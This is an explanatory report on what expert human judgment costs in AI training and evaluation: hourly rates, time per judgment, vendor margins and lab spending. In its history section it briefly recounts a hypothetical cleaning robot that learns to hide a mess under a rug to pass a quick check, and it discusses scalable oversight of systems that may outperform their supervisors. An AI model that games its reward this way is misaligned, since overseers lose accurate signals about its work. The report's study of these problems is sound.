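# What expert human judgment costs in AI training and evaluation

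## Where expert judgment enters and how its cost is counted

Expert human judgment in AI development is paid work by doctors, lawyers, programmers, scientists and others with professional or advanced academic knowledge, who show a model what a good answer looks like or assess the answers it gives. Generalist annotators do similar work without domain knowledge. Developers want experts where a layperson cannot tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. For example, a physician can see that a suggested dose is wrong for a patient with kidney disease when most people would miss it. Expert work takes time and has an hourly price, so a developer can buy only a limited amount. That limit affects how the developer trains its models, how far it can trust its test results and which supervision methods it can afford.

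Here, an item is one thing to judge, usually a model's answer to one question, and a judgment is one person's verdict on one item.

### What developers pay people to do

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project that used several kinds of paid judgment. OpenAI was turning its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate; this training set held about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then supplied preference labels, which record which of two answers is better, by ranking between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise labels and is quicker to collect than 36 separate comparisons.

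Preference training uses such verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The developer then trains the main model by trial and error to write answers that score highly. At this stage the reward model scores the answers, and no person reads them.

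In the last stage, the InstructGPT contractors graded finished models' answers. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Such grading measures a model and isn't always used to train it, but an hour of the work costs the same either way.

More recently, AI developers have begun buying rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often with points, for grading answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI systems, follows a writer who joined a project at Mercor, a vendor that recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers. Several hundred people there wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The feature attributes the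 demand to the lack of an objective test for most work outside programming. A model can practise programming against a computer's check of whether the code runs, but no such check exists for a good financial analysis, so developers have paid professionals to write rubrics. Because a rubric can be used to grade many answers, it is closer to a one-time expense than grading is.

A human baseline measures how well a skilled person would do on the same test. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to its tasks and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Many evaluations have no human baseline, and cost is a recognised reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting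 tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a baseline and how long they had. Developers that ran no baseline should explain why, and can support their explanation with evidence such as time or cost estimates.

Finally, developers pay experts to check model judges, which are language models that score, compare or rank outputs in place of a person. In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the cost and slowness of human annotation as a main reason for using them. They also explain that the verdicts need checking because they can change with the wording of the prompt. They can also be inconsistent, as when a judge scores one answer 5 and another 4, then prefers the second when it sees them side by side. So a developer who grades 100,000 answers by machine still has a reason to pay experts for a few hundred judgments, to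 find out how often the machine agrees with them.

### The cost equation

All of these purchases fit one piece of arithmetic:

total = F + N × (a + K × c)

c = w × t × (1 + o) / y

The first line adds a fixed set-up cost to a cost that grows with the number of items. The second gives the cost per judgment, which is the hourly rate times the hours needed, raised to cover review work and again to cover paid judgments that turn out to be unusable.

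The running example is a chatbot that answers health questions. Its developer wants physicians to mark each of 1,000 answers pass or fail. The physicians cost $100 an hour and need 15 minutes per answer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| F | set-up: recruiting, screening, instructions, training | $0 |
| N | number of items | 1,000 |
| a | cost of making one item | $0 |
| K | judgments per item | 1 |
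| w | billed price per hour | $100 |
| t | hours per judgment | 0.25 |
| o | extra share for review | 0 |
| y | yield: share of paid judgments that are usable | 1 |
| c | cost per judgment | $25 |

So c = $100 × 0.25 = $25, and the total is 1,000 × $25 = $25,000. That buys 250 hours of physicians' time, a little over six working weeks for one person.

The zeros and ones in the table keep the developer's bill low. If review adds 20% to the time (o = 0.2) and one judgment in ten is unusable (y = 0.9), c rises to $33.33. If the developer also wants three physicians to judge every answer, to see where they disagree, the bill rises to $100,000. If 20 physicians each spend three paid hours on training, F adds $6,000. If a physician also has to write each question, at half an hour apiece, a is $50 and the total reaches $156,000, about six times the first figure, with no change in the hourly price.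 These values are invented, but each term has a counterpart in real projects.

Set-up is the easiest cost to overlook. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors with a test, onboarded them, wrote detailed instructions for every task and answered questions in a shared chat room. The preparatory reading for *TasteVal* comes to between 96 and 384 hours in total across 24 people, which would cost $9,600 to $38,400 at the running example's price. Set-up adds the most per answer in small projects. The $6,000 of training above adds $6 per answer when there are 1,000 answers, but $60 when there are 100, which is more than the judgment itself costs.

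Yield can fall because some participants perform too well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired two groups of five people to answer hard questions. They left out one person's results from each group because the experiment needed participants who knew less than the model, and these two had beaten it without help. Losing a fifth of the judgments raises the cost of each remaining one by a quarter.

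Projects often collect only one judgment per example to save money. Ouyang and colleagues write that most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each "for cost reasons", although their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They acknowledge that several labels per example would have helped to show where people disagree. Other projects do pay for several labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41 per example with three crowd workers labelling each one, or about £0.14 per judgment.

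The price w is what the developer pays, which is more than the worker receives. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, gives a rare itemised bill for labelling 5,000 comments through the recruitment platform Prolific. Workers received £18 for a test, £54 for a pilot and £162 for the main round. The platform charged a further £77.92, a third of the wages. The total was $416, or 8.3 cents per label. The test and pilot, counted as set-up, made up 31% of the wages. These were crowd workers paid £9 an hour, so the amounts don't show what physicians would cost, but a bill for experts can have the same parts.

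Published cost figures rarely include every cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human preference data with model-generated data, prices the human data at what a practitioner would plausibly pay to commission it, based on an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000. The estimate covers only annotators' labour. That is fair for the paper's comparison, which uses the same scope for the synthetic data, but the estimate is not directly comparable with the Prolific bill, which also includes platform fees and set-up.

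### History: oversight as a budget problem

The idea that human judgment is scarce and should be used sparingly is about a decade old in AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed among its problems an objective that is too expensive to evaluate often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot meant to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues proposed stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining rare, careful evaluations with frequent use of an imperfect substitute. One experiment they suggested would reveal the reward on a random 10% of a system's attempts and test whether the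 system learned nearly as fast as when it saw every reward.

They called the problem scalable oversight. The term now covers methods for supervising AI where good human judgment is scarce, expensive or unreliable. Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names two difficulties, the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. In the equation, a larger budget helps with the 2016 version of the problem, where c is high, but in the 2022 version there may be no w at which anyone will sell a reliable judgment. As of October 2026, the methods remained mostly a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

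A year after the robot example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how much the human time could be reduced. Using a person's feedback directly as the reward was impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so the team applied the preference training described above to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in 3 to 5 seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour of human time. The team also chose the clip length partly with t in mind. Longer clips taught the system more per comparison but less per frame, and the team looked for the shortest length at which people no longer spent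 most of their viewing time working out what was going on.

Christiano and colleagues also reported that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took roughly five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. They concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because the computer already cost about as much as the person. That conclusion depends on the price of a label, which was about 0.7 cents. At the running example's $25 per judgment, the same 5,000 labels would cost $125,000, nearly all of the total.

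Judging the backflip took no expertise, and InstructGPT's contractors could skip evaluations they lacked the knowledge to make, but later buyers wanted people who had that knowledge. According to 凤凰网, developers had begun to worry that chatbots trained on people's ratings were good at sounding clever but too unreliable to be of much use. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 generalist "AI tutors", a third of its annotation team according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) reported that the company planned a tenfold increase in specialists. By August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

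The shift to experts raised both the price w and the time t. Advertised rates went as high as $400 an hour, for a civil rights attorney, in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Writing a question, an ideal answer and a rubric takes hours, while choosing between two clips took seconds.

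## What an hour of expert time costs

The $400 an hour offered to civil rights attorneys is near the top of a very wide range. *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' daily tally of advertised pay, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. It gives the median rate for each kind of work on each platform (the hiring site of a vendor or recruiter).

| Kind of work | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio |
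|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance together, roles open to US residents | $300 (Surge AI) | $24 (Volga Partners) | 12.5 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |
| Attacking models to find safety flaws, roles open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) | 3 |

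Advertised rates vary more by platform than by field. The highest rates in medicine, law, finance and software are all between $110 and $180 an hour, while rates within one field differ fourfold to tenfold between platforms. Across the ten kinds of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

Some of that gap comes from differences in the work. "Finance" can cover both a bookkeeper who checks how a model sorts expenses and a fund manager who writes out a valuation. For roles in English, platform medians run from $12 to $160, a 13-fold gap that is hard to explain if every platform is buying the same service. So the table doesn't prove that the same physician is available for $37 on one site and $180 on another.

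These are also advertised rates, and the job board that collects them earns referral fees, so it gains when people apply. Nor does a median of listings show how many people a platform hired at each rate, because a listing for two surgeons can count as much as one for 500 nurses.

### What workers report earning

Press reports broadly support the upper half of the table. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were offering $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, close to the highest software median, $110. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2026) gives $130 to $170 for primary care physicians and $110 to $130 for lawyers at Mercor, and $250 to $450 for medical fellows at Surge AI. Lu writes for a company that sells recruiting software, and many of these figures, like the table's, come from job adverts, so they are only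 a partial check.

Averages are more useful, because they reflect what vendors pay across a whole workforce. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, a profile for the investment research firm Contrary, reports an average of $85 an hour across more than 30,000 contractors in October 2025, with some specialists earning up to $200. Lu puts the Mercor average at $95. Both are well above the going rate for AI training work as a whole, which Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, puts at $31. The guide draws on job sites and sorts the work into three bands:

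- entry-level labelling at $12 to $25 an hour
- work that needs some subject knowledge at $25 to $53
- expert work at $75 to $200 or more

By these figures, an expert hour costs roughly three to sixteen times as much as an entry-level one. A pay survey by the staffing company HireArt, which Lu cites, found a smaller gap for programmers, with generalists earning $20 to $25 an hour and coding specialists $50 to $65.

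A single vendor's rates can vary widely. The $300 median for law, medicine and finance is Surge AI's, but the company's Data Annotation Tech platform paid around $30, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature on the industry. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports a wider gap, with a radiologist earning about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

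Hourly rates are a poor guide to income, since most of the work is part-time and irregular. The Star's figure of more than $4 million a day for 30,000 Mercor contractors comes to about $930 a week each. If the average rate was still $85, that is 11 hours of paid work a week. The October 2025 figure in Kim's profile, $1.5 million a day, works out at about four hours a week.

### What sets the rate

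Mercor puts credentials first in its guide. Its expert band requires an advanced degree, a licence or 5 to 10 years in a field, and Mercor attributes the higher pay to a shortage of people who can assess work that most people can't. Credentials matter most where few people hold them, and a master's degree alone is no longer scarce in this market. Scale AI, another large vendor, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to 凤凰网.

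The credential has to be scarce because the vendor is competing with the expert's other work. A radiologist who can fill a shift at a hospital has little reason to grade chatbot answers for $37 an hour. Many contractors are in a weaker position. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs adding a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Postings on Handshake, a job site that also recruits AI trainers, fell by more than 16% in a year while applications per job rose 26%, according to 凤凰网's feature. One contractor in that feature had lost his job writing for television to a production company that drafted episodes with ChatGPT. AI training was his only income when the reporter spoke to him.

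The price of expertise can fall in fields where AI is taking over paid work. Copywriters have often lost outside earnings, while physicians have so far kept theirs. A developer that budgets a single "expert rate" for both will misjudge the cost of at least one.

Pay also varies by country. When AITraining.jobs widened its comparison in law, medicine and finance from roles open to US residents to roles anywhere, the pay gap between platforms doubled from 12.5 to 25 times. AITraining.jobs attributes part of that to platforms hiring in different countries. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance in China pay teachers, engineers, architects and others 100 to 500 yuan per task, or about $14 to $71 at seven yuan to the dollar. A task can take hours, and if it takes four, the pay is between $3.60 and $18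 an hour. The platforms also keep broad rights to reuse the work commercially.

Low-paid work hasn't disappeared as the expert market grows. TIME reported in 2025 that the big money had moved to expert data, but it also quoted Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers, as seeing no decline in the older kind of workforce. Some of Meta's content moderators in Kenya had earned as little as $1.50 an hour.

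Urgency ought to raise pay, and for rare specialists it probably does. Ordinary hiring takes about 63 days to fill a post, according to Kim's profile, while a lab may want several hundred lawyers within a week, so much of what a vendor sells is speed. Contractors don't always share in the premium. 凤凰网's feature follows a writer it calls Katya, whom Mercor offered a project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. She took it because her previous project had just vanished. Later, supervisors would announce that new tasks were coming in half an hour, and contractors dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out.

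That race for tasks reflects bargaining power, the last influence on price. There are few large buyers and many sellers. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that makers of AI models provided 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Mercor had assessed 468,000 applicants by February 2025, about 15 for every contractor active that October. Contracts also forbid contractors to name the client or describe the work in detail, which makes it harder for them to find out what a task is worth. A specialist with few substitutes can still refuse a rate, but contractors who are easy to replace mostly accept it.

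### Unpaid hours and shrinking rates

The rate in an advert covers only the hours that the vendor counts. What a contractor really earns per hour is:

effective pay = stated rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Contractors spend some unpaid time before their first task. Kim describes a 20-minute interview with an AI voice agent, then an identity check, a background check, contracts and tax forms, before a contractor can log hours. Some roles add a written exercise. In its guide, Mercor advises applicants to allow two to three hours for onboarding and first assessments. A vendor can reuse an assessment for later roles, so people who get steady work spend less unpaid time per paid hour than people whose projects end early.

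Katya's first project, for example, paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone that it had been cancelled. If she had earned $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advert she first noticed, for two eight-hour days after three unpaid hours of onboarding, her effective pay would have been $45 × 16 / 19, or about $38 an hour. This calculation leaves out the time between projects, which is also a loss to the contractor. A screenwriter in the same feature spent five weeks hearing that a project was about to start.

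Pay also fell from one project to the next. On a later project, Katya did nearly the same work as on the first for $8 an hour less, and in the same time she also had to write questions that the model would get wrong. Nearly all the Mercor contractors who spoke to the feature's reporter said that demands grew, time limits tightened and pay fell as projects went on. The reporter interviewed more than 30 people along the supply chain. They don't represent all 30,000 contractors, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but their accounts agree closely on how conditions worsened.

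Time limits can cut pay more than a lower rate does. One contractor, Chris, saw colleagues disappear from the project after they went over the limit on a hard task. He began switching off the monitoring software while he read instructions, to shorten his recorded time, and when he ran over the limit he stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. If a person on $37 an hour (the advertised $45 less the $8 cut) works one unpaid hour for every four on the clock, effective pay drops to $29.60. That is about a third below $45, and the lower rate accounts for only about half of the loss.

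One retail specialist's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. This lowers t, the time per judgment in the cost equation, and cuts the labour cost of a task by 56% if the rate stays the same. But she told the reporter that she then turned off the software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a question that would defeat them, and asked another chatbot to make the result sound human. Vendors ban this because they sell their data as verified human expertise, and buyers don't want to pay a specialist's price for a chatbot's guess about its own weaknesses. So a tight limit can reduce the price per task while increasing the amount of work a developer has to throw away.

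Off-the-clock work also makes logged times too short. A developer that plans its next project from times like Chris's will underestimate how long the work takes and set the next time limit too low.

Today's price may be lower because most of the workers are independent contractors, for whom vendors don't pay overtime, benefits or payroll tax. Kim reports that contractors filed a class action in California in October 2025, accusing Mercor and OpenAI of misclassifying employees and seeking penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. *Feeding the machine* describes similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI. If courts side with the contractors, vendors will have to charge customers for the cost of employment or accept lower margins.

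### From pay to billed price

The w in the cost equation is the billed price, which includes the vendor's share. That share can be quoted as a markup or a take rate, and the two are easy to confuse. A markup is a percentage of the contractor's pay, so at 35%, $100 of pay becomes a bill of $135. A take rate is a percentage of the bill, so at 35%, the same pay becomes a bill of $100 / 0.65, or about $154. Kim's profile of Mercor gives 35% both as a markup reported in February 2024 and as the company's take rate. On $1 million of pay, the difference is nearly $190,000.

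Sacra's *Mercor*, another investment research profile, puts contractors' pay at 60 to 70% of gross revenue, the total that customers pay. On those figures, a developer pays $143 to $167 for every $100 that contractors receive.

Mercor doesn't disclose its prices, and no news report or company filing gives the share of revenue that goes to pay, but public figures allow a check. The Star's figure for pay in August 2026, $4 million a day, comes to $1.46 billion over a year. Sacra puts Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $2 billion in June and $3 billion at the end of October, which suggests $2.25 billion to $2.5 billion in August if growth was steady. On these figures, pay was 58 to 65% of revenue, which fits the lower part of Sacra's range.

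Figures from a year earlier, October 2025, suggest roughly the same split. Kim reports payouts of $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year, which is 65% of the $840 million run rate Lu gives for that month. Kim also gives annualised revenue of only $450 million, which would mean Mercor was paying contractors more than it received from customers. Most likely, that revenue figure was already out of date when Mercor announced its funding round, as the company was growing very quickly. None of these figures, for either date, is as reliable as audited accounts.

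There is less evidence for other vendors. Prolific's fee on the hate speech labels described earlier was a quarter of the bill, a smaller margin for a simpler service. An expert vendor also interviews candidates, checks identities, handles contracts and manages the project. A developer that recruits its own physicians avoids the margin but pays for this work itself, as part of the set-up cost F.

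The table below applies Sacra's range to the running example, in which physicians spend 15 minutes on each of 1,000 answers. It assumes that other platforms take the same share as Mercor, which may not be true.

| Physician's pay per hour | Billed price per hour | Cost per judgment | 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $37, the lowest platform median in medicine and nursing | $53 to $62 | $13 to $15 | $13,200 to $15,400 |
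| $60 to $70 | $100 | $25 | $25,000 |
| $180, the highest platform median in medicine and nursing | $257 to $300 | $64 to $75 | $64,300 to $75,000 |
| $300, Surge AI's median for law, medicine and finance | $429 to $500 | $107 to $125 | $107,000 to $125,000 |

A physician billed at $100 an hour therefore earns $60 to $70 an hour, which is plausible but low for late 2026. Lu reports that primary care physicians at Mercor earn $130 to $170 an hour. At those rates, the billed price is $186 to $283 an hour and the 1,000 judgments cost about $46,000 to $71,000.

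### What developers spend in total

Estimates of total spending are much rougher than the hourly rates. The most widely used figure is about $1 billion a year for each leading lab. Lu attributes it to a 2025 TIME investigation but doesn't explain how it was calculated, and TIME's newsletter from that year on the rise of expert data doesn't include it. The figure is best treated as a report of what insiders believed in 2025.

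Vendors' revenue provides a rough check on the estimate of $1 billion per lab. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. Model makers accounted for 91% of that, or $559 million. If their share was the same in October, when Mercor's annualised revenue was $3 billion, they were then paying Mercor at a rate of $2.7 billion a year. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the labs also buy from Surge AI, Turing and others. So $1 billion per lab is believable for the biggest buyers, and by late 2026 it may be too low. Kim adds that Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in 2026 on training environments alone, which are partly software and partly expert time.

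*Feeding the machine* notes that there are no good statistics, but roughly estimates the whole industry's spending at more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies. That would be well over $1 billion each. The total is hard to reconcile with the vendors' own numbers. Kim's figures for Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Invisible, mostly for 2024, add up to about $2.5 billion, and Sacra's imply about $360 million for Mercor in 2025. Total sales would have had to grow roughly fourfold in a year, unless the labs spent several billion dollars on smaller vendors and their own staff.

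Chinese labs buy from the same vendors on a smaller scale. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites Forbes's estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies, or about $83 million each on average. Forbes published the estimate on 5 August 2026, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. It came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who told Forbes what executives at Tencent and ByteDance had estimated. The figure excludes what the labs spend in China, including on piecework platforms that pay in yuan.

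### Human data beside compute

In the 2017 example from the previous section, the human labels for one Atari game cost $36 and the computing cost $25. Whether people or computers cost more today depends almost entirely on which computing costs you count.

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the total computing cost of the final training runs of top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. Zhu and Kang also calculated that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, but they warn that Mercor's unusual growth accounts for much of the rise in labelling costs and don't expect it to continue.

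The comparison is uneven because the labelling total includes everything the vendors sold, to any customer and for any model, released or not, while the computing total includes only the last training run of a few models. The computing total leaves out failed runs, research experiments and data centres. Zhu and Kang acknowledge these limits on the computing total and call their figure a marginal cost.

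Human data is a small expense next to a lab's total spending on computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 amount. A human data budget of $1 billion would be 2% of that, and $3 billion would be 6%. This comparison makes human data look smaller relative to training compute than it is, because the $50 billion also pays for running models for users.

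For smaller teams, human data can cost more than computing. Zhu and Kang give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Training it took $360 of computing and 600 high-quality examples, which they price at about $60,000, or 167 times as much. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, they estimate $14 million for 140,000 examples against about $500,000 of computing. Both data figures are estimates of what human labelling would cost at an assumed $100 per example; MiniMax hasn't published its labelling bill. At a tenth of that price, they note, the data would still cost about 17 times as much as the computing for SkyRL-SQL and 3 times as much for MiniMax-M1. Human labour is plausibly the main expense for a university group training a small model, though it isn't for OpenAI in 2026.

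### If developers paid for all their training text

Developers commission all the work described so far, but most of a language model's training text comes free from the web. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they found that the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and well above that range, at about 6,000, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap.

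Kandpal and Raffel assume that writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is 1,800 words an hour, or about $2.14 per thousand words. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and a trillion words cost $2.1 billion. They then compare the total with an estimate of training cost that covers hardware, energy and, for some models, research staff salaries.

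They deliberately set both numbers too low. Thirty words a minute is typing speed and leaves no time to think. They note that their own paper would have taken two hours to write at that rate, and that it "took considerably longer." The method puts the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much. Raising the wage to the $85 an hour that Mercor's contractors average would multiply every estimate by 22, even at the same writing speed.

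The assumption that replacement cost is the right measure of what developers owe is harder to defend. Kandpal and Raffel use it because they want to know what compensation the writers deserve, which they treat as the cost of the labour needed to produce an equally useful dataset again. But most of the writers wrote the text for some other purpose, and some had already been paid for it. Training a model on a newspaper article also doesn't use the article up. A publisher that licenses its archive doesn't charge what it would cost to rehire every reporter, and several publishers have signed such licences with AI developers.

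The method also assigns the same price to every word, whether it comes from a textbook or a page of spam. A developer that had to pay by the word would buy far fewer words and choose them carefully, so the bill for today's datasets overstates what it would spend. The low wage and fast typing make the estimate too low, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The estimate is a sound measure of how much human work went into the text, but a weak forecast of what developers would pay if the law required it.

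Even at $3.85 an hour, most developers couldn't easily afford to pay people to write their training text. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of each dataset with annual revenue at ten organisations that train large models. The text would have cost eight of them more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and three of those eight more than a full year's revenue.

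## How long expert judgments take

In the running example, a physician has 15 minutes to mark a chatbot's answer pass or fail. Reported times in real projects range from under a minute for a simple label to 16 hours for writing one medical test case. The hours per judgment (t in the cost equation) can therefore change a budget far more than whether a physician costs $100 or $200 an hour.

Few published times were measured while the experts worked. Some projects record the work with software, others ask experts afterwards how long it took, and others publish only the time they planned to pay for. A planned time is enough to work out a budget, but it doesn't show whether the experts finished in time. Even recorded times are too low when contractors stop the timer and keep working, as the Mercor contractor Chris did.

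### Writing a test case

Writing the questions is often the slowest job. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicians in China built a test of 2,500 medical cases, each with a reference answer and 30 yes-or-no criteria for grading. An easy case took about 8 hours to write, a medium one 12 and a hard one 16. A second physician then spent 2 to 4 hours checking each case. In the largest of the three teams, a case could go back to its author up to three times before the team dropped it.

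Those figures imply about 29,600 hours of writing and 5,000 to 10,000 hours of checking. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at roughly 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan per case (about $91 at seven yuan to the dollar). That works out to 40 to 46 yuan an hour, around $6, which is surprisingly low for hospital physicians, though it would not be unusual on a Chinese piecework platform. Zheng and colleagues call the hours approximate and the cost an order-of-magnitude figure, so at least one of them may be far from the true value. At the running example's $100 an hour, the same 10 to 20 hours would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per case.

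Legal questions took less time. For *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 39 legal experts turned court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases into 850 questions about Chinese law, with reference answers and grading criteria. The experts were practising lawyers and doctoral students who had passed China's legal qualification exam. This work took three hours per question on average, or $300 at the running example's price.

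Adapting an existing test can be faster still. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 80 cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's physician-written test of health conversations, to the Japanese healthcare system. GPT-5.5 translated each case and drafted changes, such as replacing a foreign emergency number with Japan's 119. A specialist then accepted the translation or the adapted draft, or rewrote the text, and two other physicians checked the result. The team budgeted 60 minutes per case, with 30 for the specialist and 15 for each reviewer. It paid about 860,000 yen, or 11,000 yen per case (a little over $70 at 150 yen to the dollar).

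Items that already exist are the cheapest. For *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected exam questions from Chinese universities and paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to screen and clean them. That left 78,009 questions, at 62 cents each. Two people reviewed every question, so each review cost about 31 cents, which would pay for less than two minutes at $10 an hour. The paper doesn't give hours alongside these costs, so this time is only a guess.

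Much of the difference between these projects comes from how much of each item existed before the expert started. An exam question comes with its answer, and a HealthBench case comes with its conversation and criteria. But starting material doesn't explain all of the difference, because the *ClinConsensus* physicians could also start from real cases and still took more than twice as long per item as the lawyers.

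Writing the cases for a new test can easily cost more than grading the answers. A case that costs $1,000 to $2,000 to write is as expensive as 40 to 80 of the running example's $25 judgments, so a developer that grades only a handful of answers per case will spend most of its money on writing. Grading becomes the larger expense if the developer reuses the cases for years.

### Grading answers and doing the task

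The best-documented grading times come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on professional work from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own jobs. In one task, an accountant must prepare a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. For the 220 published tasks, graders from the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had made them, and explained their choices in detail.

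Graders seeing a task for the first time took an average of 109 minutes to grade it, as recorded by software, at a cost of $86. Doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361, but the experts reported those times themselves, and other people in the occupation then checked and corrected them. The paper that reports these figures also gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, about 40% more than 404 minutes, so the time for doing the work is much less certain than the time for grading it.

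Both dollar figures are also low, because Patwardhan and colleagues priced the hours at the median US wage for each occupation, even though they had recruited unusually experienced people. The figures exclude a vendor's margin. At $100 an hour, one 109-minute judgment costs $182, about seven times the $25 in the running example.

OpenAI compared seven models. It collected three outputs from each model for every task and had three people grade each output, which made 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took about a year of full-time work for one person.

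Patwardhan and colleagues list this expense as a limitation of their test, and it led them to build an automatic grader from GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, they gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is then:

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

On average, the automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These figures count partial agreement as 0.5, such as when an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie. Random guessing would score 50%, so the grader achieved about three-quarters of the agreement above chance that a second expert would. It was worse at judging the strongest OpenAI models, and the comparison left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't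 grade them reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

People who reuse the test don't always follow that advice. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used a small Google model for all the grading in its main analysis. In a consistency check, three judge models agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons. But the models may share the same mistakes, so their agreement can't show that an accountant would agree with any of them.

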